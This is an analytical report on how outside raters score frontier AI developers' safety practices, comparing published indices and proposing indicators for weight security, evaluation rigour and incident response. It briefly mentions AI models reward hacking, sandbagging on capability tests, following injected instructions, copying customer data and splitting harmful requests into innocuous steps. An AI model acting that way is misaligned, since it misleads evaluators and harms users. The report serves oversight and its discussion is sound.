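# Process indicators and outcome validation in safety ratings of frontier AI developers

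## Why AI developers are rated on their practices

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A rating is a public or confidential score that someone outside the team being assessed gives the company's safety practices. The rater looks at how the company protects its models from theft, tests them for dangerous abilities before release and responds when something goes wrong. A few outside groups already publish such scores.

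Measures like these are called process indicators because they concern what a developer does to prevent harm. Raters rely on them because nothing better is available. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind these practices are meant to prevent, so raters can't check their ratings against outcomes, as a motor insurer can by comparing a driver's score with that driver's later claims.

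### Who would act on a score

Insurers have perhaps the most obvious use for a rating. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent inspection of AI companies, describes the risks as hard to insure because they are new, potentially catastrophic and poorly characterised, and notes that some insurers exclude harm from AI altogether. An insurer that could tell careful developers from careless ones would have some basis for offering cover and setting its price. Companies in a shared liability pool have the same need. They pay into one fund that covers the damage any of them causes, so each is in effect insuring its competitors, and a member that spends heavily on security will want to know whether the others do too.

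Regulators might use a score to decide which developers get lighter inspection. Customers, including government agencies, often lack the staff to examine a model themselves, and Brundage and colleagues expect them to rely on shared outside assessments. They also point out that without a credible check, a careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one while spending less.

The consequences of a wrong score depend on which of these users relies on it. An insurer loses money, but a regulator that cuts inspections because of the score removes a safeguard and exposes people outside the company to more risk.

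### Structure, process and outcome

The usual vocabulary for this comes from medicine. Donabedian (2005), in *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care*, the reprint of a paper from 1966, separated three things that one can examine when judging care:

- **Structure** is the setting: facilities, equipment, the qualifications of the staff and the way the institution organises itself. For an AI developer, it would include a security team, or a board committee with the power to stop a release.
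- **Process** is what people do in that setting. Doctors take histories, order tests and treat patients; a developer tests a model before release and acts on the results.
- **Outcome** is the result. In medicine this means recovery, restored function or survival. For AI safety it means harm that occurred, or its measured absence over a known amount of risky activity. That amount is the exposure, and without it "no harm" is hard to interpret.

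Donabedian called outcomes the "ultimate validators" of quality, but he saw several problems with using them. Factors other than care affect whether a patient recovers. Some outcomes take decades to appear, too late to be of use in the appraisal. A poor survival rate does not show where in the hospital the fault lies.

Judging process avoids some of these problems. The assessor asks whether the doctor applied what the profession currently knows to be good care. Donabedian thought such judgments were less stable and less final than those based on outcomes, but possibly more relevant to whether doctors practise medicine properly. He wrote that conformity with accepted standards had a "conditional or interim validity".

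That validity, however, depends on separate evidence that the practice works. An assessor who credits a doctor for prescribing penicillin relies on clinical research into whether penicillin helps. AI raters have much less evidence to rely on. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find no stable scientific consensus in the field, which they attribute to the pace of technical change. They add that emerging safety practices often fit poorly with established risk management. A developer can therefore fully follow an accepted practice that has not been shown to work.

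Donabedian also wanted evidence for each link in the chain from structure to outcome. For example, having a security team makes it more likely that someone tests the defences, and testing makes it more likely that someone finds a hole, but finding it helps only if somebody repairs it before a thief arrives. The further apart two links are, the weaker the inference from one to the other. In the New York evidence he reviewed, hospital accreditation, which was based on compliance with many organisational standards, did not by itself appear to be associated with better care.

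### What 27 quiet years can establish

The lack of catastrophes, even if counted as an outcome, is not enough statistical evidence to conclude that current practices work.

For illustration, nine developers over three years make 27 developer-years without a catastrophe. Under the statistical rule of three, if an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*. Here that is 3/27, or roughly 11% a year for each developer.

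Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explain the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If the yearly risk is *p*, the chance of avoiding the event is 1 − *p* in one year and (1 − *p*)ⁿ over *n* independent years. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which the chance of avoiding the event for all *n* years is 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)²⁷ = 0.05 gives 10.5%, so the rule's estimate is slightly high. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the rule for *n* above 30, but even at *n* = 20 it gives 15%, compared with the exact answer of 14%.

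The same formula gives the chance of a clean record at other levels of risk.

| True risk per developer per year | Chance of 27 quiet developer-years | Chance of at least one catastrophe among nine developers in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 5% | 63% |
| 5% | 25% | 37% |
| 1% | 76% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 97% | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 99.7% | 0.09% |

An industry in the top row should expect a catastrophe in most years, while one in the bottom row would average more than a thousand years between catastrophes. The lack of a catastrophe so far is some evidence against the top row but hardly helps distinguish the lower rows. Waiting longer would help little, because lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 developer-years without a catastrophe. With nine developers, that is 33 years, and lowering the bound to 0.1% would take more than three centuries.

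Surgeons have made the mistake of reading too much into a record with no serious injuries. Eypasch and colleagues collected published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major injury to a blood vessel. The upper bounds on the risk of these outcomes ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations, depending on the series. They judged it premature, even irresponsible, to recommend a technique based on a single series.

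The 11% figure is the highest risk the record can't rule out, so treating it as an estimate can also mislead, by overstating the risk. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that when no events have occurred, the estimate depends heavily on prior beliefs. Their example is a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging, which 167 patients had received without a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. But the older agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and an analyst who starts from that rate, with moderate uncertainty around it, estimates the new agent's rate at 0.022%.

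AI underwriters have no obvious equivalent to the older agent that radiologists could start from, and an event-free record will not settle their disagreements. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one underwriter starts with an estimate of 10% a year and another with 0.1%, and that each is as confident as if the estimate came from 100 developer-years of experience. Under the updating method that Winkler and colleagues use, 27 event-free years multiply both estimates by 100/127. The estimates fall to 7.9% and 0.079%, which still differ by a factor of 100.

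Using the upper bound as a precaution can also mislead. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn who tested positive for a rare disorder, the first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the upper bound on the false-alarm rate gave a 1.8% chance that the child was ill, while their best estimate of the rate gave 5.3%. Similarly, anyone who uses 11% as the baseline risk when estimating the benefit of a new AI safeguard is likely to overestimate it.

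A more basic obstacle to checking a rating is that the outcome doesn't vary. Nine developers may have different scores, but none has had a catastrophe, so no statistical method can find a relationship between their scores and catastrophes.

All of this assumes that the 27 years were independent trials of the same thing, which is generous. Developers borrow methods from one another, so several companies may share the same flaw. The models also change. Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier only while its performance is within a year of the best available, so most models from the start of a three-year record would no longer qualify by its end. They warn that changes to a model, or to the software around it, can make an audit finding misleading within days or weeks. A year in which models mainly answered questions is also weak evidence about a year in which they operate computers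 unattended. The bound for next year's models should probably be looser than 11%, though nobody can say by how much.

### Leading and lagging indicators

When there is no outcome to measure, evaluators can measure something that would come before it. *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide for chemical plants from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, recommends two measures for each important control (a safeguard intended to prevent, detect or limit a harmful event). The leading indicator comes from routine checks of whether staff carry out key activities as they should. The lagging indicator comes from incidents that expose a failed control, whether or not anyone was hurt.

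The distinction between leading and lagging indicators is not always clear. In *Thinking about process safety indicators*, Hopkins (2009) distinguished three measures in the guide's example of safety alarms: the share of alarm tests done on schedule, the share of alarms that fail when tested, and the number that fail in use. The second is a leading indicator under the guide's formal definition, but a lagging one under the guide's other idea, that leading indicators measure inputs and lagging ones measure results. Hopkins concluded that the label hardly matters, and that a company should ask whether its indicators show how well the controls work.

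He also asked whether the events are frequent enough to yield a rate. Deaths may be frequent enough across a whole industry, but a single site can go years without one and must count something more common, such as leaks. He advised moving back along the chain of causes only as far as necessary to reach events frequent enough to count. Measures of activity come last in this order. He illustrated the reason with Chinese coal mines, where by his figure well over 10,000 miners were then dying each year. If the mines carried out more safety audits and the deaths continued at the same rate, nobody should conclude that safety had improved.

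For AI developers, the nearest countable events are probably near misses, in which one or more controls failed but the serious harm they guard against did not follow. A near miss comes after a control has failed but may still come before a catastrophe, so it can serve as a leading indicator, a measurement that changes before harm occurs and is meant to warn of it. Evidence is needed to show whether it does. The safety centre of the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) cautions that leading metrics, like lagging ones, do not necessarily predict the future.

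### Agreement, meaning and prediction

A score can fail in several ways, and success on one count is no guarantee on the others.

Raters may disagree about the same evidence. In one study that Donabedian reviewed, two judges who sorted hospital care into two classes agreed in 78% of cases, and in 92% after they reviewed their disagreements. Some raters are also stricter than others. This distorts a ranking badly if different people rate different companies, but only a little if the same people rate everyone. In a study of three hospitals where the same two people rated them all, either rater alone would have produced the same order.

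High agreement, however, does not prove that judgments are correct. Another group of researchers asked hospital staff and knowledgeable local people about the quality of care in their hospitals. The answers were consistent enough to rank the hospitals, but 89% of them fell between "very good" and "outstanding". Donabedian found little outside evidence that the judgments were right.

Another question is whether the score measures what it claims to, which is usually called validity. BP's Texas City refinery had an injury rate one third of the industry average before it exploded in March 2005. Hopkins explains that this rate mostly reflects falls, trips and similar accidents, and has little to do with the risk of an explosion. Spills and leaks, which do bear on that risk, had risen from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.

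Raters who rely on documents may end up grading the paperwork instead of the practices. Donabedian cites a hospital whose pathologist reported one abnormality in 60 to 65% of one kind of tissue sample, but a re-examination found it in only 5 to 8%. The weights given to the parts of a score are also open to doubt. One team of researchers gave clinical records 2 points out of 107, while another gave them 30 out of 100. Donabedian regards such weights as arbitrary until someone checks them against something external.

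Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts later events. It is the property an insurer or regulator most needs. Because there have been no catastrophes to test scores against, any test has to use less severe events, and its result will be only as good as the link between those events and catastrophes.

### Whether to score before anyone can validate

One view is that an unvalidated score is worse than no score. HSE observes that failures discovered after a major incident often surprise senior managers who sincerely believed their controls were working. A good rating could lead people outside the company to believe the same. If a regulator then inspects less, or a customer gives a model more sensitive work, the rating has increased the danger. Audits do not necessarily help, because they may verify that the right systems are in place without testing whether those systems deliver safety,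 as HSE also warns.

The argument against waiting for outcome evidence is that it would come only after a disaster. HSE says that discovering a weakness through a major incident is "too late and too costly". Brundage and colleagues note that independent scrutiny of other technologies often began only after major disasters, and they argue that AI calls for more foresight. Donabedian criticized the methods of his day but thought the better ones adequate for their administrative purposes, since even crude assessments had revealed care ranging "from outstanding to deplorable".

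Waiting for a catastrophe would do little to validate the ratings. If one of nine rated developers caused a catastrophe, there would be a one-in-nine chance that it was the lowest-rated developer even if the ratings had no predictive value, so proof would require several of them. This seems a strong reason to start scoring now, but scores could still give false assurance, which should limit how much anyone relies on them.

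Anyone who builds a rating therefore has to replace the missing outcomes with events or test results that are frequent enough to count and close enough to catastrophe to be relevant. They also have to keep companies from treating the scored practices as mere paperwork. Hopkins notes that once money or regulatory favour depends on an indicator, managers have an incentive to manage the indicator itself. For example, a company that earns credit for the number of people it trains can shorten the course and train more people. An outside rater may find this hard to spot, partly because it doesn't require anyone to lie.

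## Choosing practices to score and the evidence to accept

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on a broad range of evidence about their conduct. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores only the safety frameworks in which developers publish how they identify and limit severe risks from their models. The two ratings put the largest developers in nearly the same order. But both rely mostly on what companies choose to publish, so a rater who wants to know whether a safeguard works has to ask for other evidence.

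### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. For the fourth edition of its index, published in July 2026, staff collected evidence up to 3 June from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. They then sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains.

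| Domain | Indicators | An example | Anthropic's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | Results on safety benchmarks | B- |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Who owns each risk and who oversees them | B- |
| Existential safety | 4 | Monitoring of models in use inside the company | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Quality of the whistleblowing policy | B |
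| Information sharing | 10 | Publication of the standing instructions given to a model | B+ |

Seven outside reviewers each graded the companies in the domains that matched their expertise. The Institute set no weights within a domain, so one reviewer could treat an indicator as decisive while another largely ignored it. Staff converted the letter grades to US grade points, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. They averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores with equal weight. Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI (2.28), Google DeepMind (2.01), Meta (1.32), Z.ai (0.88), Alibaba Cloud (0.87), xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33).

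Users of the index should work from these numbers rather than the letter grades, which seem to be rounded down. xAI got an F, although its 0.65 is much closer to a D- (0.7). OpenAI's 2.28 appears as a C in the scorecard and a C+ in the accompanying text.

Small differences in overall scores mean little. If five reviewers grade a domain and one of them raises a company's grade by a single step of 0.3, the domain average rises by 0.06 and the overall score by 0.01, which is the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed, or whether the 0.27 gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind is large compared with that disagreement.

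A plain average also gives indicators weights that nobody chose individually. If reviewers treat the indicators within a domain equally, each of the four on existential safety accounts for about 4% of the total and each of the ten on information sharing for under 2%. Two of those ten are whether the company answered the Institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence for now. These two provide some information about a company's attitude but are of little use to an insurer who wants to know whether its safeguards work.

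The most serious omission the Institute acknowledges is the protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, but companies rarely disclose how they protect them. The Institute also has to assume that official company reports are true, and it often cannot distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure. Its reviewers handled missing evidence in different ways. On whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation.

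Mistral told AFP that the rating framework does not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral lets users download and modify its models, and it would make no sense to mark a company down for failing to guard weights that it gives away. But indicators of testing before release matter more for such a company, because it can't recall a model that others have already copied. A rating needs a way to record that an indicator does not apply, and it should require a reason each time, or companies will use the exemption freely.

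### Scores for written commitments

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a research non-profit, took 65 criteria from a risk management framework that SaferAI had proposed earlier. The framework borrows from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. Each criterion has its own weight and receives a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A promise that a company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may consider" doing it.

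Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it for consistency. They published a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores (65 criteria for 12 companies), so a company can dispute a particular score. A company disputing its grade from the Future of Life Institute can respond only to the reviewers' comments.

Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere, the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best provision for each criterion from any of the twelve frameworks would reach 54%. These percentages depend heavily on the standard. In an earlier exercise, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge scored companies against 42 policies from *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, and the best company met 82% of them. The difference between 82% and 34% is therefore not evidence that the industry got worse.

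Two ideas from the analysis dimension are useful for designing a rating. A key risk indicator is a measurable stand-in for the level of risk, and a key control indicator is a measurable stand-in for how well the safeguards work. The framework should link them in an if-then rule. For example, with invented thresholds, if a model completes more than 20% of a set of realistic network intrusions, its safeguards must stop at least 99% of skilled testers' attempts to get help with intrusions. If the company can't meet the safeguard threshold, it should stop developing or deploying the model until it can.

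To choose the thresholds, the company also needs a risk tolerance, meaning the probability and severity of harm it is prepared to accept. Without one, it has no basis for choosing 99% over another number. Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25% on defining its risk tolerance.

The main limitation of process indicators is that they measure whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. A company can earn credit for defining a capability threshold even if it sets the threshold so high that a dangerous model falls below it. It can promise an outside audit and then hire auditors who lack the expertise. It can also break its commitments. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. Conversely, a company with strong internal practices but thin documentation will get a low score.

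The scores are also becoming outdated. They cover version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026, and the Future of Life Institute reports that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. The authors disclose one possible conflict of interest, which is that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third with 24%.

### Where the ratings agree and disagree

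Five developers appear in both ratings.

| Developer | Future of Life Institute, overall | Future of Life Institute, safety frameworks only | Stelling and colleagues, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | 21% |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | 16% |

The two overall rankings are the same except that Google DeepMind and Meta swap places. Five developers can be ranked in 120 ways, and only five of those are at least this close to a given ranking, so a random ranking would match this well about 4% of the time. However, the ratings are not independent. The Institute uses SaferAI's indicators for its safety frameworks domain and draws on SaferAI's evidence, and both teams read the same public documents. Because they share sources, they are likely to agree even when those sources are misleading.

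The disagreement over Meta is more informative. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard run by Zach Stein-Perlman and last updated in September 2025, differs from SaferAI even more on this point. Stelling and colleagues report that it scores Google DeepMind at 20% and Meta at 5%. They explain that other ratings give credit for safety research and for reports on particular models, while their own counts only commitments in the framework. Meta's framework describes concrete scenarios of how a model could cause a catastrophe and gives more detail on monitoring after release, whereas Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

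This probably explains most of the difference but not all of it. In the Institute's safety frameworks domain, where reviewers used SaferAI's own indicators, Google DeepMind still scored one step above Meta. The reviewers may have judged the same framework differently, or they may have read a better version, since Google DeepMind had updated it by then.

Meta's lead over Google DeepMind in SaferAI's rating is also very small. Meta scores 23, 27, 20 and 15% on the four dimensions, an average of 21.25%, and Google DeepMind scores 22, 21, 27 and 12%, an average of 20.5%. If risk treatment, the third dimension, counted for 40% and the others for 20% each, Google DeepMind would lead by 21.8% to 21%. An insurer could reasonably prefer those weights, because risk treatment covers the safeguards.

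Ratings of models rank developers in yet another order. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports on a tracker from the security company Gray Swan that scores how models behave as autonomous agents. Google's models are the best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, but among the worst for reward hacking, in which a model meets the literal terms of a task by cheating. Which developer is safest therefore depends on the risk, and raters should state which risk each score concerns.

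### What weights do to a grade

Anthropic's six domain grades convert to 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3 points, in the order of the table of domains above. Their plain average is 2.55, a little under the published 2.66 because the letters are rounded down. An insurer covering catastrophes might give existential safety half the weight and the other domains a tenth each:

0.5 × 1.3 + 0.1 × (2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 3.0 + 3.3) = 2.05

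A customer who mainly wants candour from a supplier might give half the weight to information sharing instead, for a score of 2.85. The same evidence can yield a C, a C+ or a B-, depending on the weights the reader chooses.

Changing the domain weights barely affects the ranking at the top, because Anthropic's letter grade is at least as good as OpenAI's in every domain, and OpenAI's is at least as good as Google DeepMind's. Only a very heavy weight on risk assessment could change the leader, since the Institute names OpenAI as the strongest in that domain, although all three companies have a C+ there.

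Weights matter more lower in the ranking. Based on letter grades alone, Z.ai scores 0.57 and xAI scores 0.45. Excluding current harms and information sharing puts xAI ahead, 0.43 to 0.18. That reversal is uncertain because an F can represent any score from 0 to just under 0.7.

Any average of scores lets strengths offset weaknesses, which is clearly wrong for some risks. Brundage and colleagues explain that a company may defend its public service well but leave the storage of its weights exposed. A thief who has the weights can ignore the public defences, however good the filters are.

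The opposite rule, which uses the lowest domain grade as the overall grade, would give Anthropic and OpenAI a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six developers an F. This discards most of the information in the domain grades. A sensible compromise is to average most indicators but let a few critical ones, such as model weight security, cap the total.

### Three levels of evidence

For any safeguard, a rater can ask for proof that a policy for it exists, that the company has installed it, or that it worked when needed or tested. Auditors call the last of these operating effectiveness. Proof at one level is weak evidence of the next, because a company can write a policy and never act on it, or install an alarm that nobody answers.

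A company's whistleblowing record can differ widely from its policy. The Future of Life Institute credits several companies with real progress on their policies, but its reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match theirs. Meta, for example, was enforcing an agreement that forbade criticism of the company, although its policy scored reasonably well.

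Policies should get some credit because they are public and easy to compare, and outsiders can notice a broken commitment only if the developer has stated it. Policies may also have legal force. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

Having a published safety policy no longer distinguishes the leading developers very well. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, lists twelve companies with published policies that cover evaluation, information security, deployment safeguards and accountability. If most serious companies have a security policy, giving a point for having one raises most of their scores by the same amount.

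### Security

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, provides the usual scale for rating how well a company protects its model weights. It defines five security levels by the kind of attacker the company could probably stop.

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional hackers who take easy opportunities.
- SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: routine operations by leading state hacking agencies and similar groups.
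- SL5: the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

Developers' security scales are numbered differently from RAND's. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* notes that Anthropic's "ASL-4" security standard corresponds to RAND's SL5, so a rater who compares the numbers directly will be off by one level. The commentary also quotes Anthropic's promise that this standard would protect against theft by states, and considers it no better than "trust us" without a fuller plan. Because a security level is a claim about which attackers would fail to break in, an outsider can't verify it by counting security products.

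A rating of security could use these five indicators:

- the RAND level that the company meets today, with the date of the assessment and the name of the assessor;
- the number of people and automated accounts that can read or copy unencrypted weights;
- the share of all copies of the weights that appear in a current inventory, including early versions and copies in customers' data centres;
- the share of routes out of the storage network that have a limit on outgoing data;
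- the result of the latest outside attack exercise, and the share of its serious findings that the company has fixed.

A limit on outgoing data slows the theft of model weights, and the delay is simple to calculate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weights fill one terabyte and at most one gigabyte an hour can leave the network. Stealing them would take 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, which gives the company a fair chance of noticing.

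1. *Policy exists.* The security policy requires a limit of one gigabyte an hour on every route out of any network that holds weights.
2. *Control installed.* Configuration records from all such networks show the limit in force, and the assessor has checked the list of routes against the network itself.
3. *Control worked.* An outside team tried to send out a dummy file the size of the weights. The limit held on each route, and security staff noticed the attempt and cut it off within a day.

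Partial installation of the limit deserves very little credit. If it covers nine of ten routes, a competent thief will look for the tenth, so a score of 90% would overstate the protection it provides.

Security is also hard to judge because a successful theft may leave no trace. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier companies have had research secrets stolen, and expect that others have too without the public knowing. A developer that reports no thefts may have good defences or poor detection, so staged theft attempts are better evidence than a lack of reported thefts.

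### Evaluation rigour

Developers test models for dangerous capabilities and use the results to choose safeguards. If the tests underestimate a model, the developer may omit safeguards that its own framework would require. The quality of a test depends heavily on elicitation, which means testers' efforts to get a model's best performance. Testers may give the model tools, allow it many attempts, or use a version not trained to refuse harmful requests.

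The number of attempts alone can change a test's conclusion. If a model succeeds at a task on 5% of independent attempts, a tester who tries once has a 95% chance of seeing it fail. An attacker who tries 50 times has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of at least one success, and can use it if they can tell which attempt succeeded.

METR (2025), in an outline of a safety and security framework, lists qualified teams, adequate resources and suitable tests among the standards for evaluation. These describe the inputs. A rater could get closer to the quality of the results with five indicators:

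- the share of the dangerous capabilities named in the framework that the company tested in this model;
- the elicitation gap, which is the difference between the best score outside testers achieve and the score the developer reported;
- whether the company ran a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment on whether the model makes people better at causing harm;
- the number of days between the first broad use of the model inside the company and the end of outside testing;
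- the independence of the outside testers.

The Future of Life Institute found that the leading developers test versions without refusal training and equip them with tools. However, no company had run an uplift trial on the flagship model that the index assessed. Only OpenAI disclosed how the timing of its outside tests related to internal use, and it said that some of the testing ended after a period of broad use by its own staff. A rater should mark down the delay but give credit for the disclosure, because otherwise developers would do better to say nothing.

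For elicitation, a policy would commit the company to testing each model with tools, repeated attempts and a version that does not refuse. An evaluation report that gives the number of attempts, the tools and the budget for this particular model would show that the company did so. The strongest evidence comes from outside testers who have the same access and more time and still cannot get a much higher score. If the developer reports 12% on a test and outsiders reach 15%, the developer's method is probably sound. If they reach 45%, it has failed, however detailed the report. (These percentages are invented.)

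Even a small gap is limited evidence, because both teams may miss the same technique or the model may deliberately underperform, which evaluators call sandbagging. Detecting sandbagging usually requires more than the ability to send the model questions.

A rater needs more than a yes-or-no answer on "external testing" to judge whether an evaluator is independent. The Institute now asks companies about their financial and governance ties to each evaluator, and any commercial dependence between them. It found that payments by developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, limit how independent the outside testing is. Paid tests can still be useful, because someone has to fund the work, and unpaid testers with two days of access may find less than paid testers with two months. A rater should record who pays, what share of the tester's income that is, whether the tester can publish without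 the developer's approval, and how long the tester had access to the model.

### Incident response

Here the useful measurements are mostly times. A rating could record:

- the time to detect an incident;
- the time to contain it, so that no further harm follows;
- the time to notify the authorities and the people affected;
- the share of incidents that the company found itself, without a tip from an outsider;
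- the share of promised repairs that somebody has tested after completion.

Each reported response time needs a fixed starting point. Suppose an AI agent starts copying customer data at midnight. An automatic alert follows after 6 hours, but an engineer reads it only at hour 30. The company cuts the agent off at hour 34 and tells the customer at hour 106. It could report 6 hours to detect, 4 to contain (from when the engineer recognised the incident) and 72 to notify (from containment). If all three are measured from the start of the incident, and detection means that a person recognised it, the times are 30, 34 and 106 hours. The rater should require the second set, with the time of the alert as an additional figure.

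Searching more thoroughly for incidents can make a company's detection times look worse. Suppose a company has found four incidents, after 2, 3, 4 and 5 hours, for an average of 3.5 hours. It then responsibly reviews its old logs and discovers three more that had each run for 60 days. Its average rises to 619 hours, or nearly 26 days. The median rises only from 3.5 to 5 hours, but the median alone would not show the three very serious failures. It seems best to publish the median with the slowest case, and to list incidents found in a voluntary search separately.

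Practices measured by time, such as incident notification, are hard to score when incidents are rare. A developer with one incident in a year has no meaningful average, and one with none has no times at all. Unannounced drills can fill the gap, provided that the rating labels them as drills.

| Level | Evidence that the rater accepts |
|---|---|
| A policy exists | A written plan names the person who notifies the authorities and sets a deadline, counted from detection |
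| The control is installed | The rota has a trained person on duty at all hours, with current contact details and the authority to send a notice without executive approval |
| The control worked | Time-stamped records from each serious incident, or from an unannounced drill, show that the notice arrived before the deadline and described the event correctly |

The authority to send the notice belongs under installation because a plan that requires an executive's signature will often fail on a weekend. Correctness matters because a company can meet any deadline by sending a notice that contains almost no information.

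### Turning the levels into a score

The three areas have 15 indicators in total. Suppose developer A has a policy for each indicator and has installed five of the corresponding controls, but has no evidence that any of them worked. Developer B has policies for nine indicators, has installed the controls for eight of those, and can show that six worked. A rating that counts only policies gives A 15 out of 15 and B 9.

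If each indicator instead earns one point for a policy, two for an installed control and three for a control that worked, A gets 20 points out of 45 and B gets 23. The order reverses only because of the points chosen, and no outside evidence shows that a working control is worth exactly three times as much as a written policy. The weights that Donabedian criticised in hospital ratings also lacked such evidence.

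Publishing the three counts side by side (15, 5 and 0 for A; 9, 8 and 6 for B) avoids the problem. A regulator deciding whether to reduce inspections could then look mainly at the last number. If a user insists on one figure, the rater should at least publish the points and let readers change them, as the Leverhulme Centre did with its spreadsheet.

The counts should also separate controls that failed from controls for which the rater saw no evidence. Neither earns credit under "worked", but a failed test reveals a flaw the company can fix, whereas without evidence the rater can't tell whether the control works at all.

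### How much an auditor may see

Most evidence that a control worked is confidential. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much an audit can establish, and they differ mainly in the access auditors have.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor may see and do | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Question several versions of one system, switch its safety filters off, interview key staff, read a few internal documents | Possible already |
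| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partly inspect the internals of several systems, read training and testing logs, see decision records and past incidents, interview staff across the company | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Fully inspect all models and pursue any concern | Not yet |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Know the company's systems, hardware and governance well enough to detect active deception | Not yet |

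Brundage and colleagues treat AAL-1 as the minimum for any frontier developer and want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. The level measures confidence in the auditor's conclusion, not whether that conclusion is favorable, so an audit could establish with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. A rating should therefore report the assurance level and the auditor's conclusion separately, because readers could easily mistake "AAL-2" on a certificate for a safety score.

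Access limits which level of evidence a rater can reach. Public documents can show that a policy exists. An AAL-1 auditor can confirm that one system has working filters by trying to get past them, but must rely on the company's statements for much of the rest. Checking the times in an incident log or the routes out of a storage network requires the records available at AAL-2. Brundage and colleagues expect audits at these two levels to catch honest errors more reliably than fraud. The two published ratings fall below AAL-1 because they rely on public material and, in the Institute's case, on companies' answers to a survey.

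A rater with more access to one product can still miss a danger in another. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole company from an accurate examination of one part. For example, an auditor may test the flagship chatbot while staff use a less restricted model with wider permissions. Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. A model may refuse a harmful request in conversation but carry it out as a series of harmless-looking steps. Raters should state the systems and configuration they examined for each score, so that users can see what it leaves out.

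*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Developers could still limit what those auditors see, so a rater should ask for the terms of access before giving any credit. Three bills in Congress would go further. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organisations. OpenAI has already agreed to "at least some form of embedded evaluators", according to Zvi in *AI #197*. If these evaluators can read incident logs and watch tests as they happen, rather than seeing only finished reports, raters could begin to score whether controls worked instead of just grading documents.

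## What other industries found when they checked process scores against outcomes

Hospitals, nuclear plants and some other industries record enough failures for researchers to compare process scores with results. Organisations with better scores usually had better results, but most of the differences were small, and the scored practices often accounted for only part of them.

### Heart attack care and deaths

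Many of the best tests use data from Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Medicare publishes how often each hospital gives certain recommended treatments, such as aspirin when a heart attack patient arrives. Its records also show which patients died, whether in hospital or after going home.

*Hospital quality for acute myocardial infarction* (Bradley, Herrin and colleagues, 2006) compared process measures with death rates among heart attack patients at 962 hospitals, using data from 2002 and 2003. The process measures covered aspirin, two other kinds of heart drug, advice on quitting smoking, and the time it took to restore blood flow to the heart. Together, they explained 6.0% of the variation between hospitals in the share of patients who died within 30 days, adjusted for how ill the patients were.

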